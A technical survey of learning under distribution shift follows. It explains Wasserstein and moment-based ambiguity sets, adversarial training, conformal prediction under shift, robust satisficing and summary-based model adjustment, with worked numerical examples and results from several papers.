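Suppose a model predicts 0 for everyone, the two training outcomes are 1 and 3, and the loss is the squared error, which averages 5. Let the cost be the squared distance and the price 3. The adversary moves each outcome z₀ to the z that maximizes z² − 3(z − z₀)², which is z = 1.5z₀. The outcomes become 1.5 and 4.5, the average loss rises to 11.25, and the average cost is 1.25. The formula gives the same loss, 3 × 1.25 + 7.5 = 11.25, where 7.5 is the average φ. With the same average cost, an adversary that had to move both outcomes by the same distance could move each by √1.25, or about 1.12. This would raise the average loss to only 10.7, because the adversary could not move the outcome with the larger error farther than the other.

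If the penalty in this example were 1 or less, the adversary would gain by moving the outcomes further and further, and φ would be infinite. More generally, the penalty has to outweigh the curvature of the loss as a function of the inputs. When it does, the search at each data point has a single peak, and plain gradient ascent finds it. Sinha and colleagues' training method draws a case, uses gradient ascent to move it towards its worst version, and updates the model on the result. This takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training. Because a high penalty corresponds to a small ball of distributions, their guarantees cover only small to moderate shifts. The guarantees also require smooth units in place of ReLUs.

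The same formula gives a certificate, which is an upper limit on the worst-case risk in the wider population. For any radius ρ, this limit is γρ plus the average of φ_γ on the training data, apart from a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. Sinha and colleagues warn that this error may be too large for security-critical uses. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network was at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. It resisted small attacks better than networks trained with the gradient methods above, but did worse than some of them against large perturbations.

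### The linear case and norm penalties

For a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, the margin on a case is m = y(θ·x). A perturbation u changes the margin by y(θ·u). The worst u of Euclidean length r points in the direction of −yθ and lowers the margin by r‖θ‖. If θ = (3, 4), its Euclidean length is 5, and an adversary with r = 0.1 lowers every margin by 0.5. If the adversary can instead change each feature separately by up to 0.1, it lowers every margin by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. The norm used for θ therefore depends on the norm that limits u.

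Under the logistic loss, reducing the margin by 0.5 raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.97 for a case on the decision boundary, but only from 0.007 to 0.011 for a case with a margin of 5. Adversarial training therefore mainly affects cases near the boundary, and it favours models with smaller weights.

If the limit applies to the average move instead, and labels cannot change, the worst-case risk takes a familiar form:

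average loss + ρ‖θ‖.

The logistic loss never rises by more than one unit when the margin falls by one unit, so moving the inputs by ρ on average can add at most ρ‖θ‖ to the average loss. If the inputs are unbounded, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a tiny share of cases very far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Statisticians had long added penalties like ρ‖θ‖ to prevent overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues describe this robustness interpretation as one explanation of why they work so well. Sinha and colleagues point out that the interpretation holds only for a limited class of convex losses and costs. Under this interpretation, such a penalty guards against a shift in which a few cases become extreme, which may not be the shift that worries the modeller.

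### The ground cost decides what counts as small

Most of the assumptions are made in choosing the function c, called the ground cost. An infinite cost rules out a change. A lender might rule out changes to an applicant's date of birth but let declared income vary, and Sinha and colleagues suggest confining changes to one region of an image where that suits the application. In their supervised experiments, they give every change of label an infinite cost.

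If the adversary cannot change anyone's label, it cannot change the overall share of repayers. The rival bank's raid lowers that share from 50% to 48%, the rise in unemployment lowers it to 40.5%, and the broker's applicants lower it to 33%. All three populations therefore lie outside every ball built with this cost, whatever its radius. Sinha and colleagues call this a "covariate-shift" adversary, but it can cause a conditional shift, which the usual meaning of that term excludes. For example, when it moves defaulters from 57 to 62, people who score 62 become less likely to repay.

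The lender could instead let outcomes change and count each change as a finite distance. Unemployment turns 9.5% of all applicants from repayers into defaulters. If each such change counts as much as moving a score by 20 points, the new population is 1.9 points away from the old one, about as far as the raid moved the scores. If it counts as much as moving a score by 100 points, the distance is 9.5 points. The lender cannot tell from old records how much a change in outcome should count.

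The units of the inputs matter just as much. With incomes in dollars and a radius of 5, the adversary can change a score by 5 points but an income by only $5, so the robust model will treat income as almost perfectly reliable. Recording incomes in thousands of dollars lets the same adversary change them by $5,000. If the distance is squared, as Sinha and colleagues do, one move of 10 points counts the same as a hundred moves of one point, which favours shifts that spread over many cases.

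### Did robustness to small perturbations carry over?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. All of them classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Some conditions were synthetic, such as adversarial attacks, added noise or simulated fog. Others used unmodified images from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a fresh test set collected to reproduce the original. People do about equally well on both test sets, so harder pictures alone don't explain why models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2.

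Models that are more accurate on the old test set are usually more accurate on the new one too, and Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this effect from robustness. They fitted a curve through 78 ordinary models to predict accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy after the shift exceeds this prediction. They also measured relative robustness, the gain in accuracy on shifted images over the same model without the robust training. A method can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, but by less on the shifted ones.

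Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and other corruptions. How well a model withstood small perturbations was therefore almost no help in predicting how well it would perform on the new photographs.

The exceptions included two sets of video frames, on which adversarially trained models beat the curve by 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. The test was to classify the worst frame among near-identical neighbours, the natural shift most like a small perturbation. But among models with the common ResNet-50 design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. The gain was more useful on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially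 trained model beat the curve there by 22.7 points, compared with 5.7 for its ordinary counterpart.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the loss of accuracy shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual data gained nothing. These numbers are dated because the classifiers are from 2020, but the ground cost has not changed, and it probably explains why adversarial training did not help across several shifts. The attacks altered each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, or used a similarly small Euclidean radius. Photographing a chair from another angle changes many pixels by far more than that, though a person would see only a minor difference.

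### The same ball around scores

A ball can also limit changes in a quantity closer to the decision than pixels, such as a score computed from the classifier's output. Long and colleagues use the maximum-displacement ball this way to build prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the true one at least 90% of the time. Each labelled image's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the true class. The basic method, split conformal prediction, takes 1,000 clean images and sets a threshold near the 90th percentile of their scores. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score would be at or below the threshold. If a shift raises no score by more than η, adding η to the threshold preserves the 90% coverage, because no quantile can have risen by more than η.

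They tested this on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, using noise, motion blur and fog at five severities. Each of the 200 trials used 49,000 corrupted images. Without correction, coverage under noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The table gives results for the mildest motion blur. To allow for having only 1,000 calibration images, the conformal version uses a higher percentile and the DRO version adds another 0.02 to the threshold. The "combined" rows also let 2% of cases move any distance.

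| Method | η | Average coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials in which sets held all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for shift | none | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, conformal | 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein, DRO | 0.008 | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Combined, conformal | 0.002 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Combined, DRO | 0.002 | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

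The Wasserstein correction restores coverage but makes the sets larger. It sometimes fails completely, putting every class in the set. This happens when the threshold is already close to 1, the maximum possible score, so that even a small addition raises it above 1.

The choice of radii is the weak point of the evidence. Long and colleagues chose the combined budget so that one of their methods would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity, which means they used knowledge of the shift. As severity increased, a fixed budget eventually became too small for every method, and they state that none of the corrections works without a budget supplied from outside.

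The correction behaves better when the score has no upper limit. In a test on driving data, a simple model predicted vehicles' positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. Long and colleagues calibrated it on vehicles going straight and tested it on vehicles that turned. A circle with a radius of 20.3 metres around the predicted position contained only 66.9% of the turning vehicles. With η = 8 metres, the conformal version increased the radius to 31.1 metres, and the circle contained 91.8%. Here too the 8-metre budget was close to the real change, since the 90th percentile of the error rose from 20.2 metres for straight driving to 29.7 metres for turning.

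### Choosing a tolerable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing asks the user for a tolerable loss in place of a radius. The user sets a target τ, which exceeds the lowest achievable average loss on the training data by some tolerance ε. The method then finds the model with the smallest k for which

E_Q(ℓ) ≤ τ + k × (distance from Q to the training data), for every population Q.

The fragility k limits how fast the loss can grow beyond the target τ as the population moves away. By the earlier argument about penalties, this condition is equivalent to requiring the average of φ_k to be at most τ. DRO fixes the adversary's budget, Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty, and robust satisficing uses the smallest penalty that keeps the adversary's net gain within the target.

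*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on each method's excess loss, which is its loss in the new population minus the lowest loss achievable there. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance.

| Method | Part that depends on the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance to the new population | none |
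| DRO | L × distance from the ball to the new population | extra loss of the best training-population model in the worst case over the ball |
| Robust satisficing | k × distance to the new population | ε |

All three bounds also include the difference between the best achievable losses in the two populations, and a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n. DRO reduces the distance that enters the bound, while robust satisficing reduces the factor that multiplies the distance, since k never exceeds L.

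Li and colleagues illustrate this with a decision x between 0 and 1, a loss of |1 − xz|, and training data in which z is always 1. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, which gives a loss of 0 on the training data but a loss of 2 if z is 3 in the new population. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.6 if nothing changes but only 0.2 if z becomes 3. DRO does poorly in this example because its bound is never lower than the bound for ordinary training.

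Which method has the better bound depends on what the user knows. If she knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO has the better bound, because she can set its radius to that size and remove the part of the bound that depends on the shift. Robust satisficing, with a target based on the same information, gives up about as much for robustness but keeps its k × distance term.

If she knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, robust satisficing has a better bound than DRO when the guess is far enough below the truth. A guess of at most 1 − k/L times the true distance is sufficient. If k/L = 0.4, for example, the guess can be at most 60% of the true distance. DRO's ball then stops well short of the new population, and DRO still gives up some performance to guard against directions in which the population will not move. If the guess is right or too large, the bounds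 do not show which method is better.

However, a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that, for convex problems, the two methods share one family of solutions, so for a given target some radius gives the same decision. The comparison therefore mostly tests how well the user can express what they know through each setting. Li and colleagues apply both methods to a stock-ordering problem in which demand will rise by an uncertain amount. When early orders were cheap and the planner greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. Its advantage narrowed as early orders became more expensive, and eventually reversed when the planner overestimated the rise.

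## How much of a shift do means, variances and higher moments capture?

The uncertainty sets described so far start from individual training cases, whereas moments need much less information. The k-th moment of a variable is the average of its k-th power, so the first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. Two populations with the same means, variances and correlations are interchangeable for some purposes, such as fitting a linear model by squared error, but they can still be almost completely different for a decision that depends on a cut-off.

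### Why people use moments

Moments take little computation to estimate. Ten variables have 10 means and 55 second moments (averages of squares and of products), and one pass through the data gives all 65. Organisations often publish averages when they can't release individual records.

Moments make worst-case problems easier too. A Chebyshev set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Any quadratic function that never falls below the loss gives an upper limit on the worst average loss over this set, because the mean and covariance determine the quadratic's average. Under mild conditions, the lowest such limit equals the worst average loss, so a search over the quadratic's coefficients can replace the search over all distributions. Kuhn and colleagues note that problems of this kind sometimes remain manageable with many variables. They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's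 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

In practice people have to estimate these moments. Delage and Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for the error. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance, their set contains every distribution Q with

(E_Q(Z) − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_Q(Z) − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E_Q[(Z − μ̂)(Z − μ̂)ᵀ] ≤ γ₂Σ̂.

For matrices, the second inequality means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. For a single variable, the new mean must lie within √γ₁ standard deviations of the old one, and the average squared distance from the old mean must be at most γ₂ times the old variance. The lender's scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.9. The rival bank's raid lowers the mean to 48 and brings scores slightly closer to 50 on average, so the set includes the new population if γ₁ is at least 0.005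 and γ₂ is at least 1. Delage and Ye show how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

Even with perfect estimates, this set contains every distribution with the right mean and covariance. More data therefore cannot shrink it to a single distribution, although it can do so for the balls of earlier sections.

That does no harm if the loss is quadratic. The average squared error of a linear model that predicts θ·X is

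E(Y²) − 2θ·E(XY) + θᵀE(XXᵀ)θ,

which contains nothing beyond second moments. Populations with the same second moments therefore have the same risk for every linear model, and the same best model.

Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, prove a similar result for a harder problem. A controller steers a system through random disturbances using only noisy measurements, and tries to minimise a cost that is quadratic in the system's state and the controller's actions. An adversary chooses the noise from a ball around a normal distribution. Letting the adversary use any noise whose mean and covariance are permitted, while limiting the controller to rules that are linear in the measurements plus a constant, gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost. Limiting the adversary to normal distributions gives a lower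 bound, and the two bounds are equal. The worst noise is therefore normal, and the controller can consider only means and covariances without increasing its worst-case cost.

### What a mean and a variance leave open

When the loss is 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other, the mean and variance constrain the expected loss much less. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the share of a population lying k or more standard deviations above its mean to at most 1/(1 + k²). For k = 3 the limit is 10%, whereas the share in a normal distribution is about 0.13%.

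The quadratic argument shows that at most 10% of cases can lie 3 or more standard deviations above the mean. Let t be a case's distance above the mean, in standard deviations. The function (3t + 1)²/100 is never negative and is at least 1 whenever t ≥ 3, so its average is at least the share of cases with t ≥ 3. Since t has mean 0 and variance 1, that average is (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. A population with 10% of cases at t = 3 and 90% at t = −1/3 reaches this limit.

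This gap leads to large safety margins when a failure must be kept rare. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) surveys such problems, including that of a power company that must limit the probability of having too little capacity for peak load. It gives 5% or less as a typical tolerance. Suppose peak load has a mean of 1,000 megawatts and a standard deviation of 50. If it is normally distributed, 1,082 megawatts are enough for a 5% tolerance. A planner who knows only the mean and variance needs 1,218. At a 1% tolerance, the figures are 1,116 and 1,497. Much of the extra capacity guards against odd two-point distributions that a few years of load records could rule out.

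Knowing that a variable is bounded narrows the range of possible outcomes, though not always by much. The lender's scores lie between 0 and 100. Suppose that 22.2% of applicants score 0, 69.4% score 60 and 8.3% score 100. This population has the same mean and variance as the original one, but the lender accepts 78% of it instead of 40%. If the middle group scored 59.9, the mean would fall by only 0.07 points and the lender would accept 8%. The quadratic argument shows that 8% and 78% are the extreme acceptance rates for a score with these bounds, mean and variance.

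Half of the applicants repay in both the original population and the one where 69.4% have a score of 60. Because the chance of repayment, x/100, is linear in the score x, its average depends only on the mean score. The share of repayers among accepted applicants also depends on the cut-off, and it falls from 80% in the original population to 64% in the other.

### Two populations with the same moments

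It is easy to construct two populations with the same mean and variance but different shares of cases below a given threshold. Suppose one has 3/4 of its cases at 1 and 1/4 at 3, and the other has 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 2. Both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, but no cases in the first are below 0.5, while 25% in the second are.

Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, use a general recipe for such pairs. Choose k points x₁, …, x_k and look for numbers a₁, …, a_k, not all zero, such that

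a₁x₁ˢ + … + a_kx_kˢ = 0 for s = 0, 1, …, k − 2.

There are k − 1 equations and k unknowns, so a nonzero solution must exist. The coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix (each row holds one power of all the points), and one solution sets aᵢ to 1 divided by the product of the differences between xᵢ and every other point. These aᵢ alternate in sign along the line. The positive ones become the weights of one population, and the negative ones, with their signs reversed, become the weights of the other, so the two populations share no points. The equation for s = 0 makes their total weights equal, and the remaining equations make their first k − 2 moments equal.

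For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the solution is −1/6, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/6. The positive numbers sum to 2/3, and dividing them by this total gives a population with weight 3/4 at 1 and 1/4 at 3. The negative numbers, with their signs dropped and divided by the same total, give a second population with weight 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 2. Their third moments are 7.5 and 6, so an analyst who also recorded the third moment could tell the two populations apart.

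With more points, two different populations can agree on more moments. With 12 evenly spaced points from 0 to 100, the two populations share their first ten moments, but 62% of one and 38% of the other lie above 50. On any fixed set of k points, different populations can share at most their first k − 2 moments. Agreement on one more would add a k-th equation for the k differences in probability between the populations, and those differences would all have to be zero.

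### Populations that agree on every moment

If the values have no upper limit, two populations can agree on all their moments and still require incompatible decisions. Cristi and colleagues construct such pairs by extending the recipe to infinitely many points. The points are 1, B, nB, (nB)^B and so on, where n and B are whole numbers of at least 3 and each point after nB is the previous one raised to the power B. Because the points spread out so quickly, the weights converge as more points are added, and they shrink faster than any power of the values grows. Every moment is therefore finite, and the equations hold for all powers at once.

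The smallest case has n = B = 3, with points at 1, 3, 9, 729, 387,420,489 and so on. Suppose these are daily demands for two products.

- Steady product: demand is 3 on all but about one day in 43,700, when it is 729 (or, far more rarely still, something larger).
- Lumpy product: demand is 1 on 74.8% of days and 9 on 25.2%. With a probability of about 10⁻²² it is 387,420,489 or more.

Both products have a mean demand of about 3.02 and a second moment of about 21.2. The steady product gets more than half of its second moment from the one day in 43,700 when demand is 729. The next demand value, 387 million, corrects the third moment, and larger values correct the higher moments.

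A shop has to order stock before it knows demand. It buys units for 0.5 each, sells them for 1, and throws away any left over. The table gives its average daily profit, with the share of the best possible profit in brackets.

| Units ordered | Steady product | Lumpy product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (33%) | 0.50 (100%) |
| 2 | 1.00 (67%) | 0.25 (50%) |
| 3 | 1.50 (100%) | 0.00 (1%) |

In this mild case, an order of 2 is a tolerable compromise, but with larger n and B, no order works for both products. The best order is a quantile of demand (here the median), and Cristi and colleagues prove that two distributions with all moments in common can have quantiles that differ by any factor. With B = 800 and n above 1,600, steady demand is almost always 800, so the best profit is 400, while lumpy demand is 1 on more than 99.8% of days. A shop that orders fewer than 8 units earns less than 1% of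 what it could on the steady product. A shop that orders 8 or more pays at least 4 for stock and sells about one unit of the lumpy product, so it loses money. Choosing the order at random doesn't help, because always ordering the average quantity would earn at least as much on average.

Pricing is different because randomizing helps against a single pair of distributions. A seller who offers a price v earns v times the probability that the buyer values the item at v or more. If the two demand distributions above describe buyers' valuations instead, the best price is 3 for one and 9 for the other. With larger n and B, any single price earns a negligible fraction of the best revenue in at least one of the two cases. But a seller who chooses between the two best prices by coin toss earns, on average, at least half of the best revenue in both.

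To rule this out, Cristi and colleagues build a family of N distributions with all moments in common. For N = 2 it works as follows. Expand the infinite product

(1 + x)(1 + x/B)(1 + x/B²)… = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …

and give the value Bʲ a weight of wⱼ. Setting x = −Bᵗ makes one factor on the left zero, so the even-numbered terms on the right must have the same total as the odd-numbered ones. Apart from a common scaling, these totals are the t-th moments of two distributions, one on the even powers of B and one on the odd powers. Replacing each factor with a longer sum, 1 + y + … + y^(N−1), splits the powers into N groups in the same way.

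For each of the N distributions, only prices within a certain interval earn a substantial share of the best revenue, and the N intervals do not overlap. However the seller randomizes the price, there is an interval that contains it with probability at most 1/N. If N and B are large enough, a seller who knows every moment cannot guarantee even 1% of the best revenue.

The third application is the secretary problem. An employer interviews m candidates in random order, has to accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. If the employer can only rank the candidates seen so far, the best rule for large m is to reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first candidate who beats all earlier ones. This succeeds with probability close to 1/e (about 0.368). An employer who also sees each candidate's score, and knows the distribution of scores, succeeds with probability about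 0.5801. For instance, she can stop at once if the first score is exceptionally high.

Cristi and colleagues prove that an employer who sees the scores but knows only the moments of their distribution cannot guarantee more than the ranking rule achieves, for any number of candidates. Their proof uses a family of distributions, each of which can put almost all its probability on a different score, say 1, 1,000 or 1,000,000. All equal mixtures of k of these distributions have the same moments, so the employer cannot tell from the moments whether a score of 1,000 is high or low. Ramsey's theorem, a result from combinatorics, then implies that for any policy there is a mixture on which it does almost no better than a policy based on ranks alone.

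In a related problem, the goal is a high score rather than the best one. When only moments are known, the guaranteed fraction of the expected highest score shrinks like 1/log m. Cristi and colleagues credit this result to Correa and colleagues and extend it.

They formalised all of these results in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. It is less clear how much the results matter in practice, because they compare a decision maker who has only moments with one who knows the whole distribution, and most people have something in between. One ordinary day's sales would distinguish the steady product from the lumpy one. It would also be hard to estimate the moments from sales records. In 1,000 days of steady demand, there is a 98% chance that every recorded figure is 3, which gives an estimated variance of zero when the true variance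 is about 12.

### Values with a limited range

The construction also needs arbitrarily large values, such as an order for 387 million units, whereas real orders from a shop are bounded. On a bounded range, the full sequence of moments determines the distribution. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as we like. The moments fix the average of every polynomial, and therefore of every continuous function, and only one distribution has those averages. This argument fails on an unbounded range because polynomials eventually grow too fast.

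For a credit score between 0 and 100, any ambiguity comes from stopping at finitely many moments, and it shrinks slowly as more moments are matched. In the family of evenly spaced pairs, the earth mover's distance between the two populations equals the gap between neighbouring scores. This distance is 33 points on the lender's scale when the populations share two moments and 9 points when they share ten. In both cases the populations have no score in common, so their total variation distance stays at its maximum of 1.

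### Means, maps and embeddings

The standard way to analyse a shift in tabular data is to look at how the means changed, according to *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023). This in effect assumes that every case moved by the same amount. After the rival bank's raid, a lender using this method would conclude that scores had fallen by 2 points, though nothing had changed below 60. For the two distributions on the points 0 to 3, the method would show no change.

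Kulinski and Inouye propose describing a shift with a transport map, a rule that sends each case in the old population to a place in the new one. For the raid, the map that moves scores the least leaves scores up to 60 where they are, sends 75 to 70 and 90 to 80, and leaves 100 in place. With many variables, such a map can be too complicated to read, so Kulinski and Inouye restrict it. A k-sparse map changes at most k variables, and a k-cluster map divides the cases into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount. With two groups split at a score of 60, the map for the raid would leave the lower group in place and move the upper group down by 5 points. The user chooses k, and a larger k makes the description more accurate but harder to understand.

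Their fast method for k-sparse maps still selects the k variables whose means changed most, so it could leave out a variable that became much more spread out around the same mean. A map also doesn't show that any individual changed. The rival bank took some applicants and others replaced them, but no applicant's score went from 90 to 80.

Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new population, often uses moments more directly. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) list several such methods in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*. CORAL (2016) aligns the covariances of the training inputs with those of the new inputs. Other methods replace the averages of a neural network's internal activations with averages from the new population. CORAL would adjust nothing for the pair on 0 to 3, because their variances are already equal. The averages of activations can differ for that pair,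 though, because activations are usually nonlinear functions of the input. For example, the average of max(0, x − 1) is 0.5 in the first population and 0.75 in the second.

A kernel mean embedding is a fuller summary. It replaces the powers of x with a similarity function, often exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), with a width h that the user chooses. The embedding gives, for every point y, the average similarity between y and the members of the population. With this function, different populations always have different embeddings, even on an unbounded range. For the pair on 0 to 3 with h = 1, the average similarity to the point 1 is 0.78 in the first population and 0.61 in the second. With h = 10, both averages are about 0.995, and an analyst would need a very large sample to see the difference. A 2006 method by Huang and colleagues corrects for covariate shift by reweighting the training cases until their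 embedding matches that of the new inputs.

### When summaries are enough to improve a model

Zhang and Rothenhäusler study a retailer that has detailed sales records from one store but only averages from the others. A standard approach, entropy balancing, reweights the first store's records so that their averages match another store's, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible, measured by KL divergence.

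The result depends heavily on which averages the lender has. Suppose the lender learns only that the mean score has fallen from 50 to 48. Entropy balancing then gives slightly more weight to every low score and slightly less to every high one, and predicts that 20.3% of accepted applicants will default, whereas the correct figure after the raid is 25%. If the lender also learns how many applicants are in each score band, the same method gives exactly 25%.

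Zhang and Rothenhäusler's own method, SAGE, uses the number of people in each subgroup and the subgroup's average inputs and outcomes. It starts from a model trained on the old records. Training has minimised the loss on the old population, so the average gradient of the loss there is zero at the model's parameters, but it generally isn't zero on the new population. To estimate the new average gradient, SAGE fits a linear regression on the old records that predicts each case's gradient from its subgroup, inputs and outcome, and then inserts the change in the averages. It adjusts the parameters by a single step in the direction this gradient indicates.

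The size of the step depends on how far each source of information can be trusted. Zhang and Rothenhäusler assume a random shift, in which many small, undirected changes perturb the population, and no adversary does. If there are n_s old records, the new averages come from n_t people, and δ² measures the strength of the shift, the best fraction of a full step is

(1/n_s + δ²) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t).

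With 5,000 old records, new averages from 300 people and no shift, the fraction is 6%. If δ² is 0.01, the old records carry about as much information as 98 records from the new population, and the fraction rises to 75%. SAGE estimates δ² from how much further apart the two sets of averages are than sampling error alone would make them. Under the same assumption, entropy balancing is equivalent to a full step when the samples are large, so it gives noisy averages too much weight.

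The method was tested on blood lead levels from a US health survey. Each linear model was trained on 1,000 people from one year for use in another year at least ten years away. The new averages were broken down by race. The table gives the mean squared error over 15 pairs of years.

| Method | Averages from 800 people | Averages from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Step size that ignores the shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
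| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Full step | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Best possible step size | 0.074 | 0.078 |

Averages from 800 people reduced the error by 31%, and averages from only ten people reduced it by 21%. In the retail data, SAGE beat the unadjusted model at all nine new stores. Entropy balancing did as well or better at three of them and worse at six. In a third test, adjusting the last layer of a neural network trained on Californian hospital payments reduced the error by 26% to 39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin but hardly changed it in Indiana and Missouri.

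These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems. The models minimised squared error, for which second moments are enough, and the summaries included average outcomes for each subgroup, so they could reveal some conditional shift. The assumption about the shift also matters, because an adversary can keep every published average fixed while changing everything else, whereas a random shift that changes unpublished quantities will usually change the published ones too.

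That assumption only partly fitted the data. If a shift is random in this sense, the standardised differences between the two sets of averages should follow a normal distribution that is wider than sampling error alone would produce. The differences in the retail data roughly followed this pattern. In the lead data, they clearly departed from it for some pairs of years, such as 1999 and 2017, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that a more structured change may have occurred in addition to the random one.

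## Which richer perturbations can be modelled?

The standard adversaries reweight or move the training cases in whatever way causes the most harm, within a limit on the total change. This often produces populations that nobody expects to meet. A hospital that wants to know what happens if its doctors order more blood tests learns little from an adversary that also makes the patients older. Researchers have therefore proposed more specific sets of changes, which require the user to know more about the shift in advance. Most of this work evaluates an existing model rather than training a new one.

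### Changing one conditional distribution

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the user choose which part of the distribution can change. In its medical example, Z is a patient's demographics and whether they have the disease, and W is whether a doctor orders a test. The adversary replaces only the distribution of W given Z, so doctors may order tests more or less often for patients with the same Z. The distribution of Z stays fixed, and everything else, such as the test result, depends on Z and W as before.

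As with CVaR, the adversary picks the worst fraction α of cases, but it must take the same fraction α at every value of Z, and it can select cases only by their Z and W. Let μ(W, Z) be the average loss among cases with a given W and Z, and let h(W, Z) be the share of those cases that the adversary selects. The worst-case risk is

max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)]/α, where h is between 0 and 1 and averages α at every Z.

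The dual looks like the one for CVaR, except that a function of Z replaces the single number η:

min over η of E[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)/α].

This formula requires estimates of both μ and η, usually from flexible machine-learning methods whose errors would bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into parts, fit the two functions on some parts and apply them to the rest, then add a correction based on the difference between the actual losses and the fitted μ. If the fitted functions converge fast enough, the error of the final estimate shrinks like 1/√n, and the method also gives a confidence interval. The variance grows like 1/α², so small values of α require a lot of data.

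The method was evaluated on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 visits to a hospital's emergency department, 2.1% of them by patients with sepsis, and the evaluation used 10,000 patients held out from training. When the whole mix of inputs could change, the patients' ages in the worst case were very different from the real ones, but the ages stayed the same when only doctors' orders for a particular medical test could change. Doctors at this hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. In the worst 39% of cases the rate was also 23%, and the estimated accuracy on those cases roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital.

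This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the figure of 39%. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here. A model that always answered "no sepsis" would be right 97.9% of the time in each of these worst cases, because the share of sick patients never changes.

The user has to know which variables will keep their distribution. As with any reweighting, the method can't cover situations missing from the records, so data from an emergency department can't show how a model would do in intensive care. The user also has to choose α, and a reasonable-looking value can allow absurd changes. In a simulation from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022), doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. When α is 0.5, the adversary can at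 most double the weight of any case, so it raises the testing rate to 54% for healthy patients and lowers it to 46% for sick ones. When α is below 0.27, the adversary makes the doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

### Naming the change in a mechanism

Thams and colleagues ask the user to describe the change with a few numbers, which form a vector δ. If W is a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a doctor orders a test, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes" given Z. The user adds a shift s(Z; δ) to these log-odds. With s = δ, testing becomes more or less common for everyone. With s = δ₀ for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones, the two rates can change separately, and the user can limit how far apart they move. Several mechanisms can shift at once, and the method covers many other types of variable, including normally distributed ones. The uncertainty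 set contains every population for which δ has length at most λ.

Each such population is a reweighting of the old one, and there is a formula for the weights. In principle one could compute the reweighted risk for many values of δ and keep the worst. But large weights make these estimates noisy, and finding the worst δ exactly is generally intractable. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation around the old population instead:

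risk(δ) ≈ risk(0) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For a single variable with s = δ, the slope g is the average covariance between the loss and W among cases with the same Z. The curvature H is the average covariance between the loss and the squared deviation of W from its mean given Z. Both are averages over the old data and need no density ratios. The quadratic can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, but fast algorithms can find its highest point within a ball.

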